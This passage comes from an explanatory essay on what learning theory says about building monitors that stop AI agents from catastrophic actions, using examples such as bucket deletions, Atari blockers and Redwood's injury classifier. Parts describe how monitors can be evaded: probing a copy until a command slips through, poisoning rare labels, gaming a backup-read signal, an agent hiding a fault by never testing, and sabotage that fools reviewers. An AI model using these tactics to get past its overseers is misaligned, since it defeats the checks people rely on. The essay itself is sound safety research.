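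More structure can help. If the inputs are lists of measurements and the harmless ones all lie on one side of a flat boundary, Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner with an oracle can give Valiant's guarantee. But this depends on knowing that the boundary is flat. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that there is little theory on how an agent can learn without ever making an irreparable error, and proposes an algorithm that abstains on inputs too unlike those it has seen. Its performance bound gets exponentially worse as the number of input dimensions grows, so it is less informative for transcripts, which have many dimensions.

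### Premises that a monitor may break

The PAC guarantee depends on several premises besides having enough examples, and more data repairs the failure of some but not others.

**Training and deployment share a distribution.** If the company adopts a new naming scheme for its buckets in June, even another million examples from May won't replace the June examples the monitor needs, which don't exist yet. The same problem arises when a developer releases a new agent or connects it to a new tool. The monitor can also change the distribution, because an agent that it stops from deleting a bucket may try setting the bucket's contents to expire instead.

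Valiant openly accepted this limit. He required the learner and teacher to agree on nearly all "natural inputs" and treated what they did with unnatural ones as irrelevant. Unnatural inputs matter a great deal for a monitor of catastrophes, since some of the worst cases may come from situations that nobody has seen before. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of such guarantees for systems that learn by acting, makes a similar point about learning from a fixed set of records. If the records don't cover the situations that matter, the guarantee can be empty no matter how simple the problem is.

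**Labels are correct.** The kind of mistakes labellers make matters a great deal. If each label has the same independent chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, more data can overcome the errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any accuracy short of perfection in this case. But this may take a lot of data when danger is rare. With a 1% error rate, a million examples would include about 10,000 harmless actions labelled "catastrophic" and perhaps one real catastrophe.

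A larger sample does not correct systematic mistakes. If labellers always mistake a certain archive for scratch files, more data will contain more examples of the same mistake. Deliberate corruption is worse. Kearns and Li proved that for a learner to reach an error rate of ε, an adversary must control less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, however much data and computing power the learner has. For 90% accuracy, that limit is about 9%.

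The limit is far tighter for rare events. Suppose that one example in a million is a catastrophe, and for each of these an attacker adds an identical input labelled "harmless". The learner then sees that input equally often with each label. It would see the same data if the input were harmless and the attacker had added the "catastrophic" labels, so it can't tell which label is correct. An attacker who controls about one example in a million can therefore hide every catastrophe. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a rule that makes some of its decisions at random can halve the worst-case error. In this example, the rule would flag each catastrophe with probability one half, which is better than missing them all but still a weak safeguard.

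**The input determines the label.** The thousand deletions violate this premise. More examples would give a learner a better estimate of the 2%, and it could report that probability instead of a yes or no, which learning theorists call a probabilistic concept. But it could identify the 20 catastrophic commands only with a new kind of data, such as a list of each bucket's contents.

**The PAC guarantee assumes that nobody chooses inputs to mislead the monitor.** Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the ways of writing a destructive command. If ordinary agents use these only by chance, it catches 99% of destructive commands. An attacker who can test commands against a copy of the monitor needs only about a hundred tries to find one that gets through, and can then use it every time. Training on known attacks can shrink the set of commands that get through, and is worth doing. But the PAC guarantee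 only limits how large that set is under *D*, so it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately chooses commands from the set.

### Models that beat the bounds

Trained models often generalise much better than worst-case bounds suggest. A large neural network can represent so many rules that the formulas above give absurdly high data requirements, yet such networks do well on fresh examples. A language model has also learned a great deal before its training as a monitor begins, so it doesn't need 168 examples of catastrophes to learn that wiping a production database is dangerous.

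*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent monitor in PAC terms and tests it. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. From past runs it estimates how likely each combination of facts is to lead to each of the others, and it intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls too low. The PAC analysis concerns how much data is needed to certify those estimates. In tests on simulated household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the task completion the agent achieved without a monitor.

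I think the reply is right about the size of the bounds. But a developer doesn't need a bound that covers a million rules, because testing the monitor on fresh cases after training gives a bound that doesn't depend on how many rules it might have learned. If the monitor catches all of 29 randomly chosen dangerous cases, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than a tenth of such cases, since a worse monitor would pass that test less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take 299 cases.

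The test cases still have to be dangerous and representative of the dangers the monitor will face. A good record on ordinary activity is very weak evidence that a monitor can recognise catastrophic behaviour. If one action in a million is catastrophic, a random sample of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of containing no catastrophes, so a monitor that allows everything would probably get a perfect score.

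Good generalisation doesn't make up for missing facts either. If ProbGuard's list of facts left out whether the pot had boiled dry, the monitor would treat a safe kitchen and a dangerous one as the same situation, and the PAC guarantee wouldn't cover that mistake. A language model may guess from experience that a bucket called "prod-backup" matters, but it has nothing to generalise from when the names are random strings that encode nothing.

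## When the deciding fact is hidden from the monitor

No amount of training will enable a monitor to pick out the 20 catastrophic deletions from the commands alone. Suppose two world states, *s* and *s*′, give the same visible context *x*. In *s* the bucket holds the only copy of live data, so *y* = 1, while in *s*′ it holds scratch files, so *y* = 0. The monitor receives only *x*, so it gives the same answer in both states. Blocking would be wrong in *s*′, and allowing would be wrong in *s*.

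Blocking at random doesn't help. A monitor that blocks with probability *q* whenever it sees *x* errs with probability 1 − *q* in *s* and *q* in *s*′, and these add up to 1 for any *q*. Over the thousand deletions, it would on average block the same share of harmless commands as catastrophic ones, so if it blocked 10 of the 20 catastrophic deletions, it would also block 490 harmless ones.

If even one such pair of states exists, no rule is perfect. How much this matters depends on how often such pairs occur and how evenly the labels divide between them.

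### The error that no rule can remove

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the action is catastrophic given the visible context *x*. A monitor that allows the action is wrong with probability *p*(*x*), and one that blocks it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*(*x*). The best it can do in that context is to choose the smaller of the two. The irreducible error is the average of this smaller number over all the contexts the monitor meets:

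irreducible error = E[min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))].

For the thousand deletions, the irreducible error is 2%, which the rule "always allow" achieves. Suppose the monitor also sees 100 commands that replace a database's encryption key, of which 70 are catastrophic, and 8,900 harmless file reads. The best rule allows the deletions and the reads and blocks the key replacements. It wrongly allows 20 deletions and wrongly blocks 30 key replacements, so the irreducible error is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.

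More data can't reduce this figure, because it only improves the estimate of *p*(*x*). Intelligence can't reduce it either, because any reasoning from *x* leads to the same conclusion in *s* as in *s*′. A more intelligent monitor may get closer to the figure by finding evidence in *x* that a weaker one overlooks. A model with detailed knowledge of how companies store data might infer the 2% without any training examples, but it still couldn't tell which commands make up the 2%.

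Real contexts are almost never identical, but they can differ in wording and still leave the monitor in the same position, as long as the differences carry no information about the label. The thousand commands, for example, all have different bucket names. Somebody could afterwards write down the 20 catastrophic names and sort the whole set perfectly, but the list would not help with the 1,001st deletion, which has a new name. For this reason, *p*(*x*) has to refer to all the world states that could have produced *x*, not just the one that did.

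The objection has some force for long transcripts, where the differences often carry information. An agent may have listed the bucket's contents an hour earlier, or a user may have mentioned a backup. The size of the irreducible error in practice is therefore an empirical question, and experiments that vary a monitor's context provide evidence on it, as discussed later.

The irreducible error also belongs to a particular *x*. Adding information to *x*, such as an inventory of live buckets, can lower the error but never raise it, since the best rule can ignore the addition. (Actual monitors can still get worse when they have more to read, as the long transcripts described earlier show.)

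A low irreducible error is weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare, as is a low average error in PAC learning. The irreducible error can't exceed the base rate of catastrophes, because a monitor that always allows the action is wrong only in the catastrophic cases. The formula also counts a lost database and a wrongly blocked scratch deletion as one mistake each. A later section gives them different weights, which can change the best answer for *x*, but the monitor must still give the same answer in *s* and *s*′.

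### Learning the probability instead

A monitor that can't learn which deletions are catastrophic may still be able to learn how likely each one is to be catastrophic. Kearns and Schapire (1994) developed a theory of this kind of learning in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*. An ordinary concept labels each input "yes" or "no", whereas a probabilistic concept gives each input *x* a probability *c*(*x*) that its label is "yes". For a monitor, *c*(*x*) is the *p*(*x*) defined above.

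Each of these four examples has a different source of uncertainty. A forecaster has too few measurements to determine whether it will rain. A particle's spin is partly random. A borderline student's chance of getting into a college depends on which admissions officer reads the application. People disagree about whether a stool is a chair because "chair" has no exact boundary.

Three of the four cases have counterparts in monitoring. A missing backup record is like the forecaster's missing measurements, labellers who disagree are like the admissions officers, and a loss near the threshold for "catastrophic" is like the stool. A developer may not be able to tell these apart from the labels alone, since in each case similar inputs are labelled 1 some of the time. The developer needs to find out which one it is, because showing the monitor more information would help with the missing backup record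 but not with the borderline loss.

The learner sees only whether each case ended in catastrophe, not *c*(*x*), the probability of catastrophe given *x*. It will rarely see the same *x* twice, so it can't estimate that probability by counting outcomes for each *x* and has to assume some structure. Suppose the risk that a deletion is catastrophic never falls as the time since the last backup grows. The learner can then sort its examples by that time, divide them into groups, and use the share of catastrophes in each group as its estimate. Kearns and Schapire prove that this method works for any probability that never falls along a single scale.

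They distinguish two goals. A good decision rule makes nearly as few mistakes as possible, and the best one answers "yes" exactly when *c*(*x*) is at least one half. A good model of probability is a function *h* that differs from *c* by more than γ on at most a share ε of inputs. The second goal is harder. A good model of probability can be turned into a decision rule by answering "yes" whenever *h*(*x*) is at least one half, and the error of that rule will be within ε + 2γ of the lowest possible. But a good decision rule may not contain enough information to recover the probabilities. "Always allow" is the best decision rule for the thousand deletions, and it would still be the best if the share of catastrophes rose from 2% to 40%.

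A developer can use squared error to compare models of probability on ordinary labelled outcomes, without knowing the true probabilities *c*. The squared error on each example is the square of the difference between the forecast and the label (0 or 1). Kearns and Schapire show that the average for a model *h* exceeds the average for *c* by exactly the mean of (*h*(*x*) − *c*(*x*))². On the thousand deletions, forecasting 2% every time gives an average of 0.0196, and forecasting zero gives 0.0200. The difference is 0.0004, which is 0.02 squared. Telling these two models apart reliably would take many examples.

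This is a good reply to the indistinguishability argument. The outcome label depends on facts outside *x*, but the probability given *x* doesn't, and neither does the risk label defined earlier, which applies when *p* is above an acceptable limit τ. So a monitor that can't learn which cases will end in catastrophe may still be able to learn, from the same data, which ones are too risky.

### A class with hidden variables

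The probability still has to be one that a learner can find. Kearns and Schapire give a class in which it can, even though part of the underlying rule concerns facts that the learner never sees. Suppose the true label is "yes" when two things hold: a list of visible conditions *M*, joined by "and", and some hidden condition *I*. If the hidden condition holds with probability α, independently of the visible facts, then

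*c*(*x*) = α · *M*(*x*),

where *M*(*x*) is 1 if *x* meets all the visible conditions and 0 otherwise. Their illustration is a drink. If it is brown, fizzy and sweet, it may be Coke or it may be Pepsi, but if it lacks any of these qualities it certainly isn't Coke.

Suppose a log records whether each command deletes storage, whether it runs in the production account, and whether it runs at night. A command is catastrophic if it deletes storage in the production account and, out of the monitor's sight, the storage holds the only copy of live data. The learner can proceed like this:

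1. It collects the catastrophic examples. All of them delete storage in the production account, but some run at night and some by day, so it drops the condition about the time.
2. It looks at every example that meets the two remaining conditions and counts how many were catastrophic. Suppose it finds 2%.
3. For a new command, it returns 2% if both conditions hold and zero otherwise.

The first step works because the hidden condition can only change a "yes" to a "no", so every catastrophic example satisfies *M*.

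The independence assumption may not hold. Teams that label their buckets neatly probably also keep better backups, so the visible label helps predict the hidden fact. If the risk is 1% for tidy teams and 10% for careless ones, a single α is wrong for both. Kearns and Schapire have another algorithm that doesn't need the assumption, provided that the probability of catastrophe depends on only a few of the visible facts. It estimates a separate risk for each combination of those facts. But the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so ten facts give 1,024 combinations, and most would have very few catastrophes to count.

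Rare events also make the definition of success too generous, much as they did for PAC learning. If γ is 0.05, a model that always returns zero counts as a good model of the 2% risk. γ has to be well below the risk, and a smaller γ requires more data. Estimating a 2% risk to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 labelled deletions. Estimating a one-in-a-million risk with the same relative accuracy takes about 61 million actions, because either sample has to contain about 60 catastrophes.

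### One more signal

A monitor's probability estimates may be correct but of little use. If it assigns every deletion the same 2% risk, the only options are to allow them all or block them all. The monitor becomes useful when the visible context separates higher-risk deletions from lower-risk ones.

Suppose the cloud provider tells the monitor whether any program has read from the bucket in the past week. The answer is yes for 19 of the 20 buckets that hold live data. It is also yes for 49 of the 980 scratch buckets, perhaps because somebody's test script opened them.

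| Read in the past week? | Catastrophic deletions | Harmless deletions | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19 | 49 | 68 | 28% |
| No | 1 | 931 | 932 | 0.11% |

The signal replaces a uniform 2% risk with a risk of 19/68 for flagged deletions and 1/932 for the rest, so a flagged deletion is about 260 times as likely to be catastrophic. A monitor that blocks the 68 flagged deletions has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It blocks fewer than three wanted deletions for each catastrophe it prevents, compared with 49 under "always block".

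But the irreducible error hasn't changed. Both risks are below one half, so always allowing deletions still makes the fewest mistakes, 20. Blocking the flagged deletions makes 50, because it wrongly stops 49 and misses one. The signal therefore doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, but it lowers the average squared error of the best forecast from 0.0196 to 0.0147. Kearns and Schapire's distinction matters for a monitor because a developer who scored signals by how much they improved accuracy would discard this one.

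A cleaner signal would also reduce the number of mistakes. If the provider answered yes for only 10 of the scratch buckets, the risk in the flagged group would be 19/29, or 66%. Blocking that group would then be the most accurate rule, with 11 mistakes.

The one live bucket that nobody had read is now among 931 scratch buckets that look the same to the monitor. It might be an archive that the company opens once a year for its auditors. To save it, the monitor would have to block all 932 deletions or get more information about the buckets.

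These risks also depend on the base rate. If only one deletion in 10,000 were catastrophic, a flagged deletion would have just a 0.19% chance of being catastrophic, with the same 95% recall and 5% false-positive rate. The figures also assume that the agent deletes the wrong bucket by accident. An agent that wanted to do damage and knew about the signal could choose the archive, or could stop the programs that read a live bucket and wait a week before deleting it. The monitor would then put the deletion in the group with a 0.11% risk.

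### Working out what the monitor cannot see

Sometimes the visible facts determine a hidden one. If the log contains a job that copies a bucket to a second provider every hour, the monitor can often infer that a copy exists.

The computer scientist Loizos Michael has studied how a learner can find rules for such inferences when its own examples have gaps. His *Learning from Partial Observations* (2007) models the gaps with a masking process, which takes a complete list of facts and hides some of them before the learner sees it. For example, (live: yes, copied: no, owner: finance) might become (live: yes, copied: ∗, owner: finance), where ∗ means "don't know". In the version in his *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction* (2014), the process may hide facts but not falsify them. The learner never finds out how the process chooses what to hide.

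A rule can sometimes give a definite answer even when some facts are hidden. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) calls a formula "witnessed" when a simple step-by-step evaluation settles its value from the visible facts alone. Suppose a deletion is catastrophic exactly when the data are live and no copy exists. If the monitor can see that the data aren't live, it can answer "no" without knowing about copies. If it sees only that the data are live, the formula isn't witnessed, and the answer depends on whether a copy exists.

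In that second case, the learner in Michael's (2010) *Partial observability and learnability* answers "don't know". Michael argues that a learner with gaps in its examples must be allowed to abstain, but only when the visible facts don't settle the answer. Without that limit, it could avoid every mistake by never answering.

The learner can only check whether a rule contradicts the facts it sees. Michael's main theorem is that a rule that is highly consistent with those facts will also recover hidden facts accurately, though the guaranteed accuracy is somewhat lower than the consistency. This gap is unavoidable, and its size depends on how adversarially the masking process hides facts.

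A modified version of the thousand deletions shows how bad the discount can be. Suppose the log has a field for whether a bucket's contents are replaceable. The field is "yes" for 500 scratch buckets and blank for the other 480 scratch buckets and all 20 live ones. The rule "contents are always replaceable" fits every record where the field is filled in. Applied to the 500 blanks, it is right about the 480 scratch buckets and wrong about the 20 live ones. A learner with only these logs would have no reason to doubt the rule. If the field had been blank at random, about half of the live buckets would have had a visible "no", and the rule would have failed the check.

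A developer should ask why facts are missing, as well as how many. For example, a log might record successful backups but not missing ones, and companies often discover that a backup is missing only when they need it.

Chaining inferences can introduce an error even when the first inference is correct. In an example from Michael's 2014 paper, a patient's record has seven values, of which the third and sixth are missing. A doctor has one rule that computes the third from the fifth and seventh, and another that computes the sixth from the third and fifth. The first rule gives 5, which is correct. The second rule then uses that 5 and gives 3, but the true value is −7. If the doctor had applied both rules to the original record, the second would have given no value because the third was missing, and the record would have had a gap instead of an error. A monitor runs the same risk if it infers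 from a job's schedule that a copy exists, and then from the copy that a deletion is safe.

A monitor can also use earlier observations to fill a gap. In lecture notes by Juba and Mirka (2015), *Lecture 24*, a robot sees a box in room 2, then leaves the room and can no longer see it. The robot wasn't holding the box when it left, and things generally stay put unless an action moves them, so the box should still be there. If such rules fail with probability η, the conclusion holds with probability 1 − η. A monitor that reads the earlier part of a transcript can reason the same way about a bucket whose contents the agent listed 40 steps ago, but other people or programs may have changed the bucket since.

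Hidden facts hinder the learning of some kinds of rule more than others. Michael's 2007 paper shows that several common kinds remain learnable in the sense of consistency, including lists of conditions joined by "and" or by "or", and weighted sums compared with a threshold. A parity rule depends on whether the number of "yes" facts in some set is odd, so a single hidden fact in that set always leaves the answer undetermined. Parities are easy to learn from complete examples, but they don't remain learnable when facts are hidden if the learner has to express its answer as a parity and a standard conjecture about computation (RP ≠ NP) holds.

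### Seeing only a few facts about each case

Bullins, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *The Limits of Learning with Missing Data*, proved that for some tasks, checking only one or two facts about each case can't produce an arbitrarily accurate rule, even if a developer checks a very large number of cases.

Their simplest proof uses two populations in which every case has two attributes, each 0 or 1. In the first population the attributes are always equal, so the cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal proportions. In the second they always differ, so the cases are (0, 1) and (1, 0), again in equal proportions. A learner that sees only one attribute per case finds that each attribute is 1 half the time in both populations. However many cases it sees, it cannot tell which population they come from, and the best prediction formula is different in each.

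The same structure can arise with buckets, where the first attribute is whether a bucket is live and the second is whether it has a backup. Suppose that at each of two companies, half the buckets are live and half have backups. At the first company, the live buckets are exactly the ones with backups, so no deletion loses the last copy of live data. At the second, someone pointed the backup job at the wrong list, so only the scratch buckets have backups, and half the company's buckets hold the only copy of live data. An auditor who checks one fact per bucket can't distinguish the companies, even after checking a million buckets. Checking both facts about a single bucket would be enough to tell which company it belongs to.

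Seeing two attributes per case is enough to fit a weighted sum under squared error, because that error depends only on the averages of single attributes and of products of two. Under absolute error, Bullins and colleagues show that a learner can fall short even if it sees all but one of the attributes of each case. They compare a population in which the number of 1s is always even with one in which it is always odd. With ten attributes, any nine look like nine coin tosses in both populations, so a learner that sees only nine can't tell the populations apart. They prove a similar limit for the hinge loss, a standard error measure for training yes-or-no classifiers.

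The shortfall they prove is permanent but small. For absolute error it is about *d*^(−3/2)/60, where *d* is the number of attributes, or about 0.0005 for ten attributes. They also give an algorithm whose error, when only one attribute is missing, exceeds the best possible by at most a constant multiple of 1/√*d*. These are worst-case results for a distribution built to make learning hard, and ordinary data can be much easier to learn from. In *Efficient Learning with Partially Observed Attributes*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten digits using only four pixels of each training image, and it still reached high accuracy. Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, so a few carry a lot of information about the rest. A randomly named bucket gives the monitor no comparable information.

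The digit experiment limited what the learner saw in training, but a monitor's limit usually applies later, when it has to judge a new action. Developers can open every bucket in a training set and label it correctly, but they can't do that for a live command without adding a check. In a longer version of their paper, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that for some problems a simple formula makes no errors, yet no learner can reach arbitrarily high accuracy unless it sees every attribute of the examples it has to judge. Methods such as the probabilistic one in *Probabilistic multi-dimensional classification with incomplete data at the prediction time* (Do, Nguyen and Grandvalet, 2026) can help a classifier make better use of the inputs it has when others are missing at that stage, but they can't get below the irreducible error for those inputs.

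### Hidden faults that show up later

A monitor that watches an agent over time may learn a hidden fact from later observations. Since the mid-1990s, control engineers have had an exact criterion for when this is guaranteed to happen, called diagnosability. They describe a system as a set of possible runs, where each run is a sequence of events. An observer sees only some of the events, and the fault is one that it doesn't see. The fault is diagnosable if there is some number *n* such that, at most *n* events after the fault, the observations always rule out every fault-free run.

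In a system with finitely many states and no endless stretches of unseen events, a monitor can be guaranteed to detect every fault eventually if and only if no faulty run can look the same as a fault-free run indefinitely. This is the indistinguishability argument applied to whole histories. Engineers can check the condition on a model of the system by looking for a loop of observations that a faulty run and a fault-free run can both repeat for ever.

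Take a backup job that runs every night and logs "finished". One Tuesday its password expires, and from then on it writes empty files. Consider three versions of the system:

- **The job logs "finished" either way.** The log of the broken system reads "finished, finished, finished" for ever, and so does the log of the healthy one. The fault isn't diagnosable.
- **A script also restores a test file every Sunday** and logs "restored" or "failed". The two logs match from Tuesday to Saturday and differ on Sunday. The fault is diagnosable within a week.
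- **The script runs only when the agent calls it,** and the agent may never do so. A broken system without tests looks the same for ever as a healthy system without tests, so the fault isn't diagnosable.

The third verdict is strict because the criterion counts any possible run, however improbable. If the agent had an even chance of running the test each week, the chance of ten weeks without a test would be about 0.1%, and somebody would almost certainly find the fault eventually. The criterion is harsh on an agent that merely forgets to test, but it is appropriate for one that is trying to hide the fault, because that agent can choose not to test.

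Delay also makes it harder to learn what actions do. In *Causal Learnability*, Michael (2011) studies a learner whose sensors may be too slow to register an action's direct effects, and finds strong negative results but also some special cases where learning is feasible.

Diagnosability assumes an observer that remembers everything it has seen. A monitor that reads only the last three days of logs may miss Sunday's "failed" entry when it judges a deletion on Thursday. The fault can therefore be hidden from this monitor even though someone with the full log could detect it.

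A monitor that has to block actions also needs the evidence before the action executes. Suppose the password expires on Tuesday and the agent deletes the original data on Thursday, relying on the backup. Sunday's test will reveal the fault, so it is diagnosable, but by then the data will have been gone for three days. To block the deletion, the monitor would need the faulty and fault-free runs to look different before Thursday's command executes. They would if the software ran the test restore before each deletion instead of once a week.

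## Learning from events that must never happen

Even a monitor that can see the deciding facts has to learn what they mean, and by the earlier calculation, that takes 168 examples of catastrophes. A company can't let real catastrophes happen to get these examples, but it can collect attempts that a person stopped in time, or invent cases. Either way, somebody has to label the examples correctly without waiting to see whether harm follows.

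### Searching for catastrophes in advance

Christiano, whose definition of catastrophe appeared earlier, proposed inventing them. His agent works in episodes, each of which produces a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle can judge any transcript, including one that no real episode produced, so training can begin before the agent has touched a real system. The agent can't consult the oracle while it acts, and a single catastrophic transcript in real use counts as failure. Before each real episode, the procedure runs like this:

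1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the oracle each transcript.
2. If the oracle marks a transcript as catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If the oracle marks none, start the real episode.

To see why this process ends, suppose the learning algorithm needs at most *M* corrections to reach a good policy that never produces a catastrophic transcript. (Christiano assumes such a policy exists.) Each pass through step 2 supplies one correction, so there are at most *M* passes. Beyond those, each episode needs only one search, which finds nothing. After that search, the agent is safe in every possible environment, including the real one. Unlike the PAC guarantee, this one doesn't require the training cases to resemble the real ones.

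The procedure also works for a monitor. In this case, the invented environment is a single visible context, and the monitor outputs "allow" or "block". The result is catastrophic if the monitor allows something it should have blocked.

Step 1 is the hard part because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Caldwell and colleagues' agents made an average of 49 tool calls per run. If each call could return only ten different results, there would be 10^49 sequences of results to search.

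Christiano therefore suggested replacing the search with an adversary, a second model that plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Before each real episode, the agent and the adversary play games until the adversary has lost *N* in a row. If the adversary wins a game, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with +1. If the adversary loses, it gets −1. This is a form of adversarial training: finding inputs that a model handles badly and training it on them.

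The guarantee is now much weaker. If the adversary loses 299 games in a row, we can be 95% confident that it wins fewer than 1% of games against this agent. But that bound applies only to this adversary, and the agent may face a situation that the adversary would never produce. Christiano himself saw serious problems with the method and didn't expect it to work on its own.

Even an unlimited search can't supply a fact that the monitor doesn't have. Suppose the search covers the contents of each bucket as well as the command, and the oracle marks every deletion of the only copy of live data as catastrophic. Any deletion command could target a bucket that holds the only copy, so the search keeps finding catastrophes until the monitor blocks every deletion. The convergence argument still holds, because "always block" never allows a catastrophe, but this policy also stops the 980 harmless deletions.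 An oracle that judged decisions instead wouldn't help, because all 1,000 commands would get the same label.

### What the oracle has to know

In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two difficulties that the procedure above combines. The first is oversight, or telling whether an action was good. Filan, the interviewer, gives the example of a robot chief executive at Amazon, whose board can't make the robot's decisions itself and can't be sure how to evaluate them. The second is reliability. Even if the training labels are perfect, a system may fail on a rare case in use, where running the labelling process on every action would take too many resources.

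Most of the hidden facts in the bucket example cause trouble only for reliability, since somebody can investigate every bucket in a training set.

Christiano later called information *inaccessible* if nobody can check it even once during training and a model trained on checkable facts wouldn't report it correctly. What Alice will say next is accessible because we can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking may not be, even if a model represents her thoughts in detail to predict her words.

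Training a monitor on cases we can check doesn't reliably teach it to judge the cases we can't. Suppose a company trains a monitor on its reviewers' verdicts about sabotage. The monitor might learn to recognise sabotage, or it might learn to predict what the reviewers would say. Both rules fit all the training data, because the labels are the reviewers' verdicts. They differ when an agent's sabotage is good enough to fool the reviewers, which is when the company most needs help. More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't favour the first rule over the second.

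A model may still generalise in the intended way, just as a physics simulation that predicts tomorrow correctly may also predict next month. But as a reader of Christiano's argument pointed out, correct generalisation isn't much use if we can't tell it from incorrect generalisation. I think this objection is strong when the monitor judges an agent's secret purposes, but weak when it judges whether buckets were deleted, because a developer can check a sample of its answers about buckets.

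### A blocker for Atari games

Instead of inventing catastrophes, researchers can block real attempts and train a monitor on them. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) on agents learning to play three Atari games. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. When the agent proposed a catastrophic move, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers saved each screen, the proposed move and whether the person had blocked it, then used this data to train an image-recognition network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophic moves, accepting more false alarms, and it supervised the agent for the next 12 to 24 hours.

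Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as one.

| Game | Outcome that counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | About 1 per 10,000 frames, against 1 per 200 with no supervision |

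The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when attached to other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A monitor can therefore be robust even against an agent that seeks out catastrophes, at least when the catastrophe is as simple as crossing a line on a screen.

Road Runner was harder. The player runs from a coyote, but the agent had a reason to die: dying at the right moment on level 1 makes the game repeat part of the level, where the agent can earn more points than on level 2. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

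Labelling mistakes also caused some of the deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but didn't bring it to zero.

Both problems arose even though the game was an easy case for a monitor. The coyote is on the screen, and the agent can avoid it by moving away at the last moment. The researchers called such catastrophes "locally avoidable" and used no others. A person supervising the agent only had to recognise immediate danger and didn't need to be good at the game. The thousand deletions are locally avoidable too, since blocking the command saves the data, but the monitor can't see the danger.

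The method also gets more expensive as the agent improves. The human time it takes is

time per label × observations per catastrophic attempt × catastrophic attempts needed.

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 attempts from an agent that started out that careful would take about 110 days of continuous watching, even for a concept as simple as "near the bottom of the screen". For a coding agent that tries something catastrophic once in a million actions, collecting 120 attempts would mean watching ten times as many actions.

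Penalties without the Blocker didn't work either, as the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent gradually forgot how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn.

### An injury detector for stories

Five years later, Redwood Research tried to get much closer to perfect reliability by adding invented cases, in a project Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The "catastrophe" was a fourth sentence that introduced a new physical injury. A classifier scored each proposed sentence, and the system rejected any that scored above a threshold.

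Human contractors served as the oracle. Ziegler told Filan that he wanted a type of catastrophe that only people could judge, because researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult a person.

The team started with 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction, of which 10% contained injuries. It then collected cases that fooled the classifier, in three rounds:

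- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, watching the classifier's score as they edited.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier examples, which produced another 12,514.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score.

On 100,033 fresh examples from ordinary stories, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, or about 0.08%. The classifier without adversarial training also missed 2, so the invented cases made no measurable difference to ordinary performance. Both classifiers reached this rate by rejecting any sentence with a score above about 0.18%, a very strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

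A story generator can tolerate false alarms because it can write another sentence, and human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. But a user who wants an agent to delete a particular folder can't accept a different deletion instead. If one action in a million were catastrophic, a monitor with a 25% false-positive rate would raise about 250,000 false alarms for each catastrophic action.

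Adversarial training made deliberate attacks harder. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. They only had to get the score below 5%, which is much easier than getting it under the strict threshold. But after publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote an extremely violent sentence that scored 0.10%, low enough to pass the strict threshold.

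So a classifier that missed about one injury in 1,200 on ordinary stories could still miss a blatant one that somebody found in less than an hour of searching. The PAC guarantee leaves open this gap between average error and worst-case safety. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", but they don't show that the approach is hopeless. The classifier was small by today's standards, and the team later listed several things it would do differently.

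Two of the team's explanations matter for anyone who invents catastrophes as training examples. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier had few examples of the worst failures. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise telltale signs of its attackers' writing, which would make it look more robust against them without making it better at detecting injuries in general.

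As in the Atari games, the classifier's input contained the evidence it needed, because a person could usually label an example by reading four sentences. Neither experiment tested a monitor that lacked the deciding fact. They show that learning to detect catastrophes without ever missing one can be hard even when the monitor has the evidence.

### Outcomes that the learner never sees

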